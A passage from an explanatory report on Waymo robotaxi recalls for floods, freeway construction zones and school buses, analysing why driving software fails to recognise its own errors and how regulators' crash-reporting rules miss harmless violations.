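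The recall report does not mention remote assistance, so the absence of a help request is again an inference. The inference is weaker here than for the school buses, because low confidence is the trigger for help requests that companies describe most often, and this software apparently had low confidence that the road was passable. The car may have requested help and driven on before anyone answered. More likely, the software treated slowing down as a sufficient response to low confidence and did not request help.

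The car probably had time to ask for help. A car travels 176 feet in three seconds at 40 mph but only 44 feet at 10 mph, so slowing down gained the time a remote agent would have needed. The car also had little reason to hurry, since it had no passenger. An agent might not have been able to judge the water's depth from a camera image either, but could have advised the car to wait or take another route.

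Despite the software's doubt about the water, the case still counts as an unrecognised failure.

### A flood recall without a software fix

Recall 26E026 covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- or sixth-generation ADS. Waymo applied an interim remedy to all of them on the day of the flood. It used weather controls and map changes to stop sending cars out at times and in places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo described these limits as "additional", so it must already have had some, but they had not kept a car off this road on a day of very heavy rain.

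The interim remedy did not change how the software responds to water. NHTSA noted in its reply that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and told the company to describe one in an amended report. Waymo does not seem to have published one since.

Events in November suggest that Waymo still relied on keeping its cars away from floods. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that a storm flooded parts of the city on 18 November, and that Waymo paused its service after several of its cars had caused traffic jams. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service*. The following Monday, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again, before rain and exceptionally high tides arrived. St. Clair (2026) reported Waymo's agreement with the city's mayor to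 do so in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*.

One of the cars affected on 18 November stopped in front of water spouting from the street, as the San Antonio car should have done, but it blocked one of the few passable lanes, according to *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026). Blocking a lane is much less serious than losing a car in a creek. The stop isn't evidence that Waymo had corrected the defect, because the recall concerned faster roads and the cars may always have stopped for floods on city streets.

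Keeping cars off the road works even if their software misjudges every flood. But it depends on people predicting where and when the water will rise, and on 18 November floodwater reached some cars before they were paused.

### Thirteen entries into freeway construction zones

On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review incidents in which its cars had driven into construction zones. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, according to Fox News. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more cars did the same. The zones had been planned in advance, as Waymo acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

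The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how it handled closures. The limits applied only to Phoenix, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (Sunil, 2026). On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo suspended all driverless freeway driving the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation automated driving system, all capable of driverless freeway travel.

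Waymo attributed the problem to software that could fail to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding "other freeway hazards", or do both.

If the software does not recognise the zone, it treats a closed lane as an empty one, and nothing prompts the car to slow down or request help. The Phoenix entries were of this kind, since Waymo wrote that the cars did not recognise the ramp closure signs.

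A ranking error is different because the software may recognise the cones and still drive between them, much as it detected the pole but gave it a low damage score. Waymo did not name the other hazards, but one may have been a merging vehicle. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", where the lanes came together (The Washington Times, 2026). If another vehicle was squeezing in, the software could have ranked the empty lane behind the cones as the safest place to go.

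Driving through the cones might even have been right for a moment, since a human driver about to be hit may do the same. But the human would then brake, while Waymo's cars could drive on "at speed" among workers and machinery. A ranking error explains this less well than it explains the entry, because the hazard at the merge would soon have been behind the car. After that, the software must have either failed to recognise the zone or treated it as too weak a reason to slow down. Failure to recognise the zone therefore probably contributed to some of the Bay Area cases too, though Waymo did not say which cause applied to which car.

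Waymo did not say whether any of the 13 cars requested help. At freeway speed, a request sent when a car reached the cones would have come too late to keep it out of the closed lanes, but a request sent from inside them could still have shortened its drive there.

### Why the same error repeats

Waymo's cars share software, so an arrangement of signs or cones that misleads one car is likely to mislead the next. Human drivers also make the same mistakes as one another, and some will follow the car in front into a closed lane. But they differ in eyesight, experience and attention, so when one driver misreads the cones, a driver behind will usually read them correctly.

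The strength of the effect on 18 May is uncertain because Waymo did not publish how many of its cars passed the closures correctly, or whether the seven that entered all did so at the same place. If hundreds of cars drove past without trouble, small differences in traffic or position must have mattered a good deal.

The repetition also shows that the first car's mistake did nothing to protect the others. A car can in principle report an unexpected closure so that the company can reroute other cars, but only if it recognises the closure. Otherwise, each later car arrives without warning. A remote agent who received a question from the first car could also have alerted colleagues, but without a question nobody at the remote centre had a reason to look. The same problem occurred in Phoenix in 2023, when two cars hit the same towed pickup several minutes apart.

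The warning then has to come from people who learn of the error some other way, which takes longer. In Phoenix, the committee first met nine days after the first entry, and the other five entries happened in that time. In the Bay Area, the committee met the day after the entries, which is fast for a company but was too late to stop the second through seventh cars.

Shared software lets a company respond quickly once people know about a problem. Waymo could take every car off the freeways at once, and it installed the June update across its driverless fleet in two weeks, faster than any authority could retrain several thousand human drivers.

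### Slowing down before the software is sure

The first version of the recall report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, promised little more than software improvements and "additional operational protocols". Waymo detailed the measures in an amended version on 2 July. They differ in how much the car has to detect before they help.

| Measure | What it should prevent | What the car must detect first |
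|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of construction zones | Entering a zone unawares | The zone |
| Ranking zones above other freeway hazards | Entering a zone to avoid something else | The zone |
| Slowing down when the car may be in a zone | Driving at speed among workers | Signs of a possible zone |
| Better identification of planned closures | Reaching the closure at all | Probably nothing, if staff supply the information |
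| More remote assistance capability inside zones | Continuing through the zone | Not published |

The first two measures correspond to the two stated causes, and each works only if the software recognises the zone. Slowing down requires only that the software detect a possible zone. Suppose it detects a few cones and a parked truck but cannot determine whether the lane is closed. Before the update, the car might have kept driving at speed until the software confirmed the closure. Now the car is supposed to slow down first, which gives the software more time to detect further signs of a closure and makes any collision less severe.

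The drawback is that a car will sometimes slow down unnecessarily on an open freeway, which drivers behind may not expect. This is acceptable if the software responds to reasonable evidence and slows gradually, but it makes the threshold of evidence for slowing important.

The San Antonio car had also slowed down for a possible hazard, but Waymo called that behaviour a defect. The two recalls are consistent, because slowing down makes a car less dangerous in a construction zone but doesn't keep it out of floodwater. In both cases, though, slowing down only gives more time for a further response. On the freeway, the car may then recognise the construction zone, or a remote agent may help it leave. In San Antonio, there was apparently no such response.

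How much the agent helps depends on what Waymo meant by "more Remote Assistance capability", which it did not specify. If signs of a possible zone now alert an agent automatically, the change is substantial, because a human would see the scene before the software had classified it. If agents only have more options once a car requests help, a car that doesn't recognise the zone will still drive through it without involving them. In either case, neither the slowing nor the agent helps if the car detects no sign of a zone.

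### Closed lanes again in the autumn

Waymo began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It filed a new recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

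Three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That description is poor, because three cars with shared software made the same error at the same closure.

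The June remedy did not keep the cars out of closed lanes, and it is hard to say whether it made entries rarer. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but by the autumn it had more cars and had added freeways in Miami and Austin. It also mentioned "other events" in the spring that it did not count. The measure meant to slow the cars may still have worked, but the published accounts do not give their speeds in the autumn.

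On 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. The agency noted that they had done so despite the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones.

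## Why a vehicle can fail to detect its own error

Waymo's cars passed school buses, hit chains and entered closed freeway lanes both before and after the company changed their software. The mechanisms differed, but in most cases the car apparently drove on without asking for help. A general argument explains how this can happen to any car that determines for itself when to ask. It has four premises:

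1. The car sends a help request only when its own software's estimates meet a trigger.
2. Some of the software's errors come with high confidence.
3. Whatever checks the software's judgment often relies on the same sensors, maps or models as the judgment itself.
4. Many errors meet no resistance from the outside world that would reveal them.

If the premises hold, a vehicle will make some errors without requesting help, but that could mean one a day or one a decade. How much this matters depends on measurements, which are more encouraging for some kinds of error than for others.

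### Requests start with the car's own estimates

At Waymo and Aurora, remote staff only answer requests from the vehicles. May Mobility, another driverless vehicle company, described a slightly different rule in a letter to Senator Markey. Its agents suggest or approve driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Under such a rule, a car could give its plan a very high score and still need approval. But the software must first recognize that the plan falls outside pre-approved behavior. If it classifies a closed lane as open, it will treat driving there as ordinary and won't request approval.

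Any list of situations in which a car must always ask for human help has the same problem. For example, a rule to ask at every flooded road works only when the software has classified the road as flooded.

### High confidence in a wrong answer

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90 percent of the judgments it makes with 90 percent confidence are right. To test this, engineers group the model's judgments by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its judgments that were right.

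Even a perfectly calibrated model makes some errors with high confidence. Of 1,000 judgments it scores at 99 percent, about ten are wrong, and a vehicle that requests human help only when confidence falls below 95 percent won't request it for any of them.

A real model's calibration is also only an average over the inputs that engineers tested, so the model can be overconfident on unfamiliar ones. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tested them on held-back subtypes. For example, a model might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, then be tested on ships. On four of the five test sets, accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on the unfamiliar subtypes, but confidence fell by only 7 to 16.

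An average can hide overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. In one of their models, mean confidence on familiar subtypes was 93.4 percent and accuracy was 91.0 percent, a gap of 2.4 points. On unfamiliar subtypes, mean confidence was 82.3 percent and accuracy was 60.7 percent, a gap of 21.6 points. If one input in a hundred were unfamiliar, the overall gap would be 2.6 points. An engineer who looked only at that number would see little sign that the model was badly overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, where it was wrong most often.

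Su and colleagues also degraded the familiar pictures until accuracy fell by as much as it had on the unfamiliar subtypes. Confidence then dropped by 17.3 points on average, compared with 9.9 for the unfamiliar subtypes. A low-confidence trigger may therefore be better at catching errors caused by fog than errors about an odd vehicle in good light. In Phoenix, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup, a familiar type of vehicle moving in an unfamiliar way, but Waymo published no confidence scores for it.

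These tests used still photographs, and most of the models had been trained from scratch. Starting from a model with broader training reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found something similar in driving. It tested how models interpret clean and degraded road images, and found that their accuracy and the reliability of their confidence did not always change together.

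Engineers can rescale a model's confidence after training. When Su and colleagues did this using familiar subtypes, the gap narrowed but did not close. Simple rescaling also leaves the judgments in much the same order of confidence. If a wrong judgment scores higher than a right one, no threshold can flag the wrong one without also flagging the right one.

### Working as designed, but not well enough

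Cars can stop or contact remote staff when they detect a fault in themselves, but they can also make errors without having a fault. The car industry's ISO 26262 standard covers faults, such as a sensor that stops sending data. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, such as those in the Cruise crash, where every part worked as designed. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO 21448 advises against treating these insufficiencies as faults because they need different measures.

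*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes a car that passes parked vehicles and cannot correctly predict what the pedestrians hidden behind them will do. The paper links this weakness to a gap in the car's specification. One possible remedy is to require training data that includes labelled hidden areas. Without that requirement, the car can pass all its self-tests, because they check its parts against the same inadequate specification.

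Under ISO 21448, developers should identify "triggering conditions", the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. These are unrelated to the triggers for help requests. For instance, a low damage score for a pole caused no harm until a car tried to pull over in an alley where poles stood level with the road.

Developers can test the dangerous scenarios they know about, but the standard also covers unknown hazardous scenarios. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the standard as requiring developers to show that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets their acceptance criteria, and to keep monitoring the system once it is in use. Such monitoring makes sense only if some dangerous scenarios will first be discovered on public roads.

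"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers. If they have not thought of a scenario, they have not written a specific trigger for it. The car then requests help only if a general trigger, such as low confidence, fires.

### Two checks with the same blind spot

An obvious remedy is to add a second check. How much it helps depends on a simple formula:

share of errors that both checks miss = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

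Suppose checks A and B each miss 10 percent of errors. If their misses are unrelated, B misses 10 percent of the errors that got past A, so together they miss 1 percent of all errors. If they tend to miss the same errors, B may miss 90 percent of those that got past A. Together they then miss 9 percent of all errors, so adding B barely helps.

Safety engineers like redundancy because the miss rates of independent checks multiply. Two such checks that each miss one error in a thousand will together miss only one in a million. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested whether neural networks err independently in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They trained networks to classify small, simple images and varied the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, where 0 means no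 relation and 1 means that they always err together.

For two checks that each miss a share *p* of errors, with a correlation of *ρ* between their misses, the joint miss rate is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If *p* is one in a thousand and *ρ* is 0.6, the pair misses about one error in 1,700 instead of one in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues reduced the average correlation to zero by changing how they trained the networks, but this made each network less accurate. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently. The formula applies to a robotaxi, but the figure of 0.6 may not, because their images were toy examples.

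Data from real sensors give a better idea of how much the misses overlap. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector over the same recorded drives and noted which detector found each of 187,544 objects. The joint miss rates in the table are calculated from their counts.

| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both would miss if unrelated | Both did miss | Lidar misses, given that the camera misses |
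|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 28% |
| 10 to 30 metres | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 46% |
| Pedestrians, any distance | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% | 64% |
| Traffic cones, any distance | 53.0% | 55.5% | 29.4% | 38.7% | 73% |

The miss rates are high because these were research detectors and the counts include distant and partly hidden objects. A robotaxi also gets many more chances to detect an object as it approaches. The comparison between the columns is more informative. Within 10 metres, lidar found 72 percent of the objects the camera missed, so adding it helped considerably, even though both sensors missed the same object nearly twice as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. For traffic cones, which mark closed lanes, lidar found only about a quarter of those the camera missed. Some of that overlap comes from distance,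 since small, faraway cones are hard for both sensors to detect.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that cameras and lidars make each kind of mistake roughly independently, since bad weather may make a camera miss an object but make a lidar report one that isn't there. This is plausible for weather but less so for an object's size and distance, which affect both sensors in the same direction. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds that independence can break down when a software delay or a frozen frame corrupts the data before the system combines it.

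Independent sensors cannot correct an error that arises after sensing. Even if camera and lidar agree that there is a pole ahead, the software can still assign it a low damage score. Another sensor also could not have corrected the feature that prioritized getting out of a school bus's way over waiting for it.

Waymo's published architecture gives evidence both for and against the idea that the same flaw can cause a driving error and prevent its detection. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one foundation model behind the driving software, the simulator that tests it and the "Critic" that evaluates it. A mistaken assumption in that model could therefore affect both the driving and the evaluation. However, Waymo (2026) wrote in an August blog post that its cars have an "independent onboard validation layer", a separate AI system that monitors every path the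 driving software proposes.

A validation layer could catch the driving software's errors, but only if it is independent of that software. With its own way of recognising a closed lane, it could stop a car from entering one. If it relied on the driving software's description of the road, it would approve a path into a closed lane that the software had described as open. Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes in October and November. If the validation layer was running in those cars, it either did not detect the closures or did not treat them as a reason to stop.

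### Errors that the road does not expose

A car can correct some mistakes because they have physical effects it can detect. A car that misjudges its grip on a wet road starts to slide, and its wheel sensors register the slide. Cruise's car stopped dragging a pedestrian only because of wheel slip.

When a car passes a stopped school bus, nothing blocks its way, and it reaches its destination sooner than if it had waited. A closed freeway lane may even be emptier than the open ones.

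The premise is weaker for collisions and floods, because poles, chains and deep water all resist a car. But the car usually meets that resistance too late for a request for human help to be useful, as when it registers a pole only by hitting it.

Errors with no immediate consequence are also hard to learn from. To train a monitor that detects errors, engineers need examples in which someone has marked the software's judgment as wrong. A collision provides that mark automatically. If a car illegally passes a school bus and nothing happens, its own record looks like that of a successful trip until a person, or a system with other information, marks the error.

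### How often research monitors miss errors

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) measured how well a small network could detect the mistakes of a lidar-based object detector. They left the detector unchanged and trained the network on the detector's internal activity over four successive frames, a period of 1.5 seconds. They tested the network on 6,019 frames from recorded drives, for which they had the correct answers. In 918 of these frames, the detector had missed or badly misplaced at least one road user in the corridor up to 50 metres ahead.

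The best monitor from Yatbaz and colleagues flagged 66 percent of the frames in which the detector had missed an object, but also 37 percent of the frames in which it hadn't. Using the detector's own confidence to tell a frame with a miss from one without was right only 44 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this is because misses are more common in crowded scenes, where the detector is also more likely to find at least one object that it scores very highly. They used only the highest score in each frame, which is a crude measure, and a company's own trigger would probably do better. But an object that the detector has missed entirely may have no score.

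In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested monitors for a model that plans a car's path. They counted a plan as a failure if it strayed more than two metres on average over three seconds from the path a human driver had taken, or if it would have caused a collision that the human's path avoided. By this measure, 1,606 of 5,119 plans (31 percent) failed.

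The best monitor in the study used only the car's motion, its navigation command and the planned path. Discarding the 20 percent of plans that it rated riskiest lowered the failure rate among the rest to 17 percent. Even a perfect monitor would have left 14 percent, because more than 20 percent of all plans were failures. Nearly nine in ten of the discarded plans were real failures. This is the best evidence here that a monitor can detect many failures from information the car already has.

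The monitors had partly learned to recognise difficult manoeuvres. They scored very well overall at detecting plans that headed in the wrong direction, mainly because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among sharp turns alone, they were close to chance. They were also much weaker at detecting plans that came within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, though coming that close matters more for safety than deviating from one human's path. Given one such plan and one that kept its distance, the monitors correctly identified the closer one about 70 percent of the time.

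Neither study shows how often a working robotaxi detects its own errors. Both used research models that err far more often than any company could accept on public roads, and a company can train its monitors on much more data. Both monitors also learned from errors that researchers had already defined and labelled, so they may detect unforeseen errors less often than the results suggest.

### The cost of asking more often

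The number of unrecognised failures depends on three quantities:

unrecognised failures = encounters × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

An encounter is a situation in which a wrong judgment would matter. The error rate is the share of encounters that the ADS misjudges, and the detection rate is the share of those errors that its triggers catch.

In February 2026, Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has one encounter per mile and that the software gets one in 10,000 wrong. The fleet then makes about 400 errors a week. If the cars' triggers catch half of them, about 200 go unrecognised.

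The company could catch more errors by lowering the level of doubt at which a car asks for help, but the cars would then ask more often when they were right. Yatbaz and colleagues measured this trade-off for their monitor. When it caught 50 percent of errors, it also raised false alarms on 24 percent of the frames without errors. The false alarm rate rose to 50 percent when it caught 80 percent of errors, 64 percent when it caught 90 percent, and 76 percent when it caught 95 percent. The table applies those rates to the imaginary fleet and assumes that an agent spends 30 seconds on each request.

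| Detection rate | Unrecognised failures a week | False requests a week | Agents needed at all times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 0.96 million | 47 |
| 80% | 80 | 2.0 million | 100 |
| 90% | 40 | 2.6 million | 127 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.0 million | 151 |

For comparison, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty. The last column is a minimum because it assumes that requests arrive evenly and agents are never idle. Going from 90 to 95 percent catches 20 more errors a week but adds about 470,000 false requests, more than 23,000 for each extra error caught.

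Errors are rare, which is the main reason for these numbers. In the original test, 15 percent of frames contained a miss, so at the 50 percent setting more than a quarter of the alarms were correct. In the imaginary fleet, only about one in 4,800 of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. Agents who saw that many false alarms might start approving requests without looking closely, and some of the errors that the triggers caught would get through anyway. For one alarm in ten to be correct at a detection rate of 95 percent, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 76 percent to less than 0.09 percent.

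A robotaxi company should be able to do much better than this monitor, which its designers present as only one signal among several. Agents also would not have to answer every request, because the car often finds an answer before an agent responds. But that answer comes from the same software that made the request. If the software is highly confident in a wrong answer, it may cancel a request that an agent would have answered correctly.

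### Novelty detection and better models

If models are overconfident in rare scenes, a separate check could look for scenes unlike those in the training data. The evidence is mixed. In the path-planning test by Advani and colleagues, a score for how unusual the camera images were did no better than chance at predicting failures. In a second test, on software that maps lanes, the best novelty score was useful, ranking a bad map as riskier than a good one 73 percent of the time. Su and colleagues found that standard novelty scores only weakly flagged their unfamiliar subtypes.

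Novelty detection also would not address many of the errors that robotaxis have made, because they involved ordinary things such as school buses, utility poles and traffic cones. A novelty detector might have flagged a pickup travelling backwards at a slant, but it would be unlikely to flag a pole. According to Waymo, several of its cars' errors came from how the software scored or ranked things it had already detected.

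Another approach is to look harder where a missed object would matter most. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) points out that rechecking doubtful detections cannot reliably find a missed object, because "a missed object leaves no detection to refine". Its method starts with a quick, low-resolution view of the scene. It then inserts imaginary objects at different places and tests whether the planning software would change its action. Where the action would change, the method examines the real image at higher resolution. It also rechecks the detections on which the current action depends.

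On three driving datasets, this method used about a quarter of the pixels of a full high-resolution view and produced the same action in about 98 percent of frames. It also recovered many more of the important objects missed in the first view than a uniform view of the whole frame with the same number of pixels did. The result shows that a system can search for objects it has missed without first having any sign that it missed them.

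However, the method inherits the planner's mistakes. If the planning software would drive into a pole because it assigns the pole a low damage score, inserting an imaginary pole with the same score would not change its action, so the method would not check that area. The method also compares the detector's output with that of the same detector at higher resolution, so it cannot reveal an object that the detector misses even in the sharper image.

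The most convincing reply to the argument is that better models would make fewer errors. In the formula, halving the error rate halves the number of unrecognised failures without adding any false requests. Models are improving quickly, and a future ADS may rarely make the errors that led to these recalls.

But the detection rate could fall at the same time, because engineers tend to find and fix the most noticeable errors first. Suppose the imaginary fleet's errors drop from 400 a week to 100, but its triggers catch only 20 percent of them instead of 50 percent. Unrecognised failures fall from 200 a week to 80, a large gain in safety. But they now make up 80 percent of all errors instead of 50 percent, so the number of help requests is a worse guide to how often the cars go wrong.

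Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, doubts that better models alone will be enough. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, since some of its rivals rely on a single large model, but the company's own recalls support his claim.

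### Limits of logic and limits of engineering

The trigger for a help request is a calculation on the software's estimates, so it gives the same result whenever the estimates are the same. Suppose an open lane produces the same estimates as a closed lane whose cones are hidden behind a truck. The car must then either ask for help in both cases, which sends a false request at every open lane that looks like this, or ask in neither and miss the closure. More computing power cannot help, because the information that would distinguish the two scenes never reached the trigger. A second check can help only if it receives information that the first did not.

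The school bus in Atlanta may have briefly presented this problem, if its lights and stop arm really were out of the car's view.

While a car's information is incomplete, no trigger can catch every error without ever sending a false request for help. A company can reduce the share of errors that go unrecognised by accepting more false requests. A car that asked for help before every manoeuvre would never fail to ask, but it would be useless as a taxi.

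Engineers can improve on the remaining limits, which include how often different scenes produce the same estimates, how closely the vehicle's confidence matches its accuracy, how often two checks miss the same error, and how many false requests for help the staff can handle. The studies above show some ways to do this.

According to Waymo's account of its recalls, the software had the information it needed at the flooded road in San Antonio and at some of the school buses, and a better rule for using that information would have been enough to prevent those failures.

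Engineers can write a rule to catch an error only after someone has recognised the error. Waymo could correct the priority given to school buses once it knew that its cars were passing them, but until then neither the cars nor their help-request triggers flagged the behaviour as a problem.

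## Who noticed these failures, and how many go uncounted

In nearly every case so far, someone or something other than the car's driving software noticed the error. Some of these observers were there for another purpose, such as the cameras on Austin's school buses, which are meant to catch human drivers. The table lists the first observer on the public record and the time from the first known event to a fix.

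| Case | First known observer | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise dragging, October 2023 | Remote staff, who saw and heard it live | At most 31 days for Cruise's test cars |
| Chains and gates, from December 2022 | Not published | Two years, and collisions continued |
| Utility pole, May 2024 | Not published, but the car needed a tow | 16 days |
| School buses in Austin, from August 2025 | Cameras on the buses | 90 days, and violations continued |
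| School bus in Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Whoever filmed the video that a television station aired | 44 to 56 days, if the recall covers this case |
| School bus in an unnamed city, 22 September 2025 | Waymo's field monitoring | 44 to 56 days |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Not published, but the flood carried the car away | Same day for limits on driving; no software fix published |
| Freeway construction zones, from April 2026 | Not published for Phoenix; at least one passenger in the Bay Area | 38 days to suspend all freeway driving; new software in June, but entries resumed in October |
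| Police traffic break on Interstate 280, November 2026 | Police officers and a driver who filmed the car | None by the end of November |

Waymo's field monitoring comes closest to a company's system detecting its own error. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo did not explain how the monitoring works or how soon it detected the first known school-bus event, which led to no citation. If software found the event by searching the car's logs, a computer did detect the error, but only after the car had passed the bus.

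Noticing a failure helps little if the information isn't passed on. Cruise's remote staff seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, but Koopman found that the company's crisis team in San Francisco had to discover this for itself early the next morning.

### From a bus camera to a citation

The cameras in Austin produced the most evidence. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how they work. Software sends footage of a possible violation to a contractor, Bus Patrol, whose staff discard clips that do not seem to show an offence under Texas law. The district's police review the rest and mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for these robotaxis is Waymo.

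This process also begins with software that has to recognise a violation, so it can miss some. But the cameras are on the bus, so their software does not have to determine from a distance whether a stop arm is out, or account for whether the robotaxi is blocking traffic. A mistake in Waymo's driving software would therefore be unlikely to make the bus cameras miss the same event.

The process is slower than a help request. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), written by the district's lawyers on 20 November, reports three more violations that they had learned of since 18 November. The latest violation on record at that point dated from 14 November, so news of all three took at least four days to reach the lawyers, though the police may have known sooner.

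### Why harmless violations are the least visible

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a loading school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. It hit nobody and carried no passenger who might have complained. The NTSB relied on video evidence, and the bus had several external cameras.

On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo told the agency the same day and filed the required crash report five days later. Waymo said the child had minor injuries.

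Only the Santa Monica incident required a crash report, even though the Austin car clearly made an error and it is still disputed whether the Santa Monica car did. The reporting rules depend on what a car hits, not on whether its software was wrong.

An error like the one in Austin could persist for a very long time before a crash exposed it. NHTSA told Fox 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or 3.6 a year. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives a survey-based estimate that drivers pass school buses illegally 42 million times a year. Even if every death involved an illegal pass, that would be about one death per 12 million passes. Injuries are presumably more common, but the great majority of violations cause no injury or damage.

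The same arithmetic applies to Waymo's record of no collisions. Austin had recorded 24 passes by mid-January. If one pass in ten led to a collision, there would still be an 8 percent chance of 24 passes without one. The true risk is surely far lower, but 24 harmless passes are too few to show that.

### What NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has governed crash reports since 16 June 2025. It applies to named companies and covers crashes on publicly accessible roads in which the automated driving system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. The order defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can count as involved without touching anything, for instance if its braking contributes to a collision between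 two other vehicles.

The table applies the order to some typical events.

| Event | Report to NHTSA |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | Within five days of notice |
| A robotaxi hits a pole and needs a tow | Within five days of notice |
| A robotaxi breaks a cheap chain, with no other vehicle involved | By the 15th of the following month |
| Another car bumps a stationary robotaxi, with no injury, tow or airbag and damage of no more than $1,000 | None |
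| A robotaxi touches a chain and damages nothing | None |
| A robotaxi passes a loading school bus without contact | None |
| A robotaxi drives through a closed freeway lane without contact | None |

The $1,000 threshold has limited effect on the cases here because it mainly removes minor bumps in which another driver hits a robotaxi. If the robotaxi hits an object and causes any damage, the company must still report the crash.

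A company's duty to report a crash begins when it receives notice from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint. A company that breaks this rule faces a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day. But if a car brushes a gate at 2 mph without detecting the contact, and nobody complains about the damage, the company never receives notice and has no duty to report.

In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the crash reporting order but objected that the new version drops some reports and does not meaningfully address underreporting.

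In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA responded to 14 public comments and left the order unchanged. It declined to collect reports of near misses, saying this would add to the burden on companies. It also declined to collect total fleet mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support comparisons between companies. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would give the public another chance to comment.

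The agency has a reasonable case for not requiring companies to report near misses, which are hard to define and could easily outnumber the roughly 5,400 ADS crashes it expects companies to report each year. Its case is weaker for traffic violations that a company has already confirmed. Requiring Waymo to report every school-bus citation would have produced a few dozen short reports.

NHTSA also pointed out that it can learn of problems from complaints and the media, and that companies must report safety defects whether or not a crash has occurred. Both routes worked in the school bus case. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it had no crash reports, only the media report from Atlanta. Waymo's recall followed in December. But the investigation began 25 days after the event, and it might not have begun then if nobody had filmed it.

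### California's notices to driverless operators

Federal vehicle law covers vehicle safety, not driver conduct, Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad, so states have to decide what happens when a computer breaks a traffic law. California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

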